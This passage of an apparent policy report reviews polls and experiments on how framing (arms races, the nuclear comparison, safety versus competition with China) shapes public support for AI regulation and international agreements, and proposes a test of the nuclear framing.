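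Participants then judged whether the U.S. should invest more in military AI "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race", and whether it should cooperate with China "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". On average, they weakly agreed with both policies. Only the Musk article made a clear difference, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. None of the articles raised support for cooperation much. Warning people about a race may therefore reduce their support for racing without making them more willing to back an agreement.

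The Hawking article contained the same warning and had no such effect, so the warning alone cannot explain the result. A larger flaw for this report's purposes is that every participant read the opening passage about an arms race. GovAI could therefore compare the effects of different articles about the race, but could not measure the effect of seeing the phrase "arms race" against not seeing it.

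A more recent pilot study is too small to add much. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports that 42 people estimated the chance that the United States and China would agree to pause AI development. Those who had first imagined a crisis between the two countries gave an average of 19 per cent, against 13 per cent for the others. Participants were also forecasting what governments would do, rather than saying what governments should do.

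Short texts on other subjects have changed views about policy. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues) found that Americans who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures alone, including those of menacing film robots, made no difference. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), an experiment with 2,142 Americans, found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies.

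### The terms of an agreement

Two large studies varied the content of proposals rather than the language used to promote them. Both used conjoint experiments, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between proposals for AI rules that would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. Their preferences for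 governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

Respondents in five of the seven countries favoured international rules, but those in the United States and China, where that preference would matter most, did not. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. These results are no evidence of public pressure on either government to negotiate, though American indifference would also leave a president free to do so.

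The same people judged rules for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They modestly preferred international rules for the workplace and policing, and preferred them more strongly for warfare. This is perhaps the best available evidence that treating AI as a security matter makes people more favourable to international agreement, although they were judging actual military uses of AI, not a comparison between AI and weapons. Yet governments have chosen to leave military AI out of most of their agreements.

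Gallego, Kuo and Raviv examined international agreements more closely in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, which surveyed 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States in mid-2024. The proposed agreements had between 40 and 160 member countries, and enforcement ranged from none to global. The UN, the EU, China, the United States, or India and Brazil together would lead the drafting. People preferred broad membership, leadership by the UN and some form of enforcement. The smallest proposed group was more than four times the size of the group of nine states that signed the Paris Declaration, and no proposal was for a deal between the United States and China alone.

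Gallego and her co-authors also found that people most often named autonomous weapons and job losses when ranking their concerns about AI, but that personal data was the subject that most increased support for a proposal. They could not fully explain this difference, but suggest that people may think governance works better for privacy. If so, framing a danger as more frightening will not necessarily win support for a treaty on it, because people also have to believe that the treaty would work.

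### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have mostly asked about national rules, and the answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. In it, 63 per cent chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 per cent chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could quote either figure accurately. The first question could not show support for safety standards because it did not mention them, much as a remedy went unmentioned in Entman's example of the Gulf War debate.

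Support for a pause seems to depend on wording in the same way. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. A Quinnipiac University poll in autumn 2026 also offered the option of slowing development, which 47 per cent chose, while 30 per cent chose a pause, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The polls differ in other ways, but the option of slowing down probably attracted many people who would have accepted a pause if it had been the only cautious choice.

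Questions about competition with China vary even more. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a Fox News poll of registered voters. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for RAND, and *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC.

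| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach", or moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI" | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care |
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | How important is it that the US be the world leader in AI? (0 to 10) | 72% answered 6 or higher |
| Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 chose care, 2 in 10 speed |
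| El Balad, autumn 2026 | Should safety come before staying ahead in innovation? | 81% put safety first |
| El Balad, same poll | Is it important that the US keeps competing with China on AI? | 69% said it was |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | How important is it for the government to compete with China on AI? | Slightly under half said "extremely" or "very" |

Large majorities of Americans want their country to lead in AI, but most choose safety when a poll makes them pick between the two. A politician who cites only the first kind of question can claim public backing for a race. The forced-choice questions are not neutral either. The TIME poll described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried mainly about China could have chosen it for that reason.

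These questions also leave out the choice that arms control would offer. They are about whether the United States should be careful even if China is not, which in the prisoner's dilemma means holding back alone. Under a treaty both countries would hold back, and some people who reject unilateral restraint might accept that. In the 2024 poll, 50 per cent wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, while 23 per cent wanted it to build as fast as possible and outpace China. But the first option describes American enforcement more than a negotiated limit. In its 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating safety standards with allies, which 55 per cent supported and 26 per cent opposed.

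Distrust would be an obstacle to a treaty with China. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys in which Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most and the other's least. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a campaigning organisation, 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. Respondents might answer differently if a poll described how inspectors would check compliance.

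Sargent and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion. When they asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, "none of the above" was the most popular single answer, but multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular of the actual options. They also report that people who valued American leadership more were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above", though this association was weaker for multinational partnerships than for any other option. Wanting America to lead is therefore compatible with accepting international management, but it doesn't make people especially likely to prefer it.

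### The missing test of the nuclear comparison

No experiment found so far tests the nuclear comparison itself. Pollsters have used nuclear wording, mostly from the 2023 CAIS statement on extinction. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. A YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute later that year found 70 per cent agreement with similar wording, according to Portfolio's *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges intelligenciától* (2023). Neither poll gave some respondents a version that left out nuclear war, so the results don't show whether mentioning it raised or lowered agreement.

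Among those who disagreed, 36 per cent said that other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change. Putting AI beside nuclear war may make it seem more serious, or it may lead people to decide that it doesn't belong there. In GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, from the survey of around 2018, Americans gave the impact of harmful AI an average rating of 2.29 and that of weapons of mass destruction 3.04, although they thought the two about equally likely to cause trouble. That gap may have narrowed since. In the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

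A proper test would give all participants the same facts about AI and then divide them into five groups. One group would read nothing more. The other four would each read a different passage of equal length, comparing AI's dangers with nuclear war, proposing an agency like the IAEA, calling for a new Manhattan Project, or comparing AI's dangers with a pandemic. The pandemic group matters because any effect of the nuclear war passage might come from talk of catastrophe in general. Participants would then say how soon governments should act, and whether they supported a crash programme or an agreement with China that let foreign inspectors into American data centres. They would also divide a fixed budget between present and future harms, a choice that Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales did not require.

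Such a study is affordable. Suppose half of people support the agreement and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Each group then needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

Five groups would need about 7,850 participants in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Detecting a 2-point change would require 9,800 participants per group. Researchers would also have to question the same people again after about a month, since an effect that fades within days would matter little to a negotiation lasting years.

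### Negotiators and agendas

The people who draft treaties may respond differently from voters to the same words. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is an informed observer's impression, but researchers could test it. Smetana, of Charles University in Prague, has already run an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British officials, varying how much public support they were told a nuclear strike would have. A similar sample could read an AI proposal with and without the nuclear comparison. Surveys of AI experts can instead measure how dangerous they think the technology is. In one that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead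 to an outcome such as human extinction.

Framing effects that build up over years are harder to isolate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, links differences in media framing to differences in opinion across Europe. But people choose what they read, and editors write for the readers they have, so the link does not show which came first. To find out whether a frame changed the text of an agreement, researchers would have to compare successive drafts and ask the negotiators why they altered them. The UN's comparison of drafts from the 2026 NPT conference shows that drafts can be compared when they are public, but most AI agreements have appeared only in their final form.
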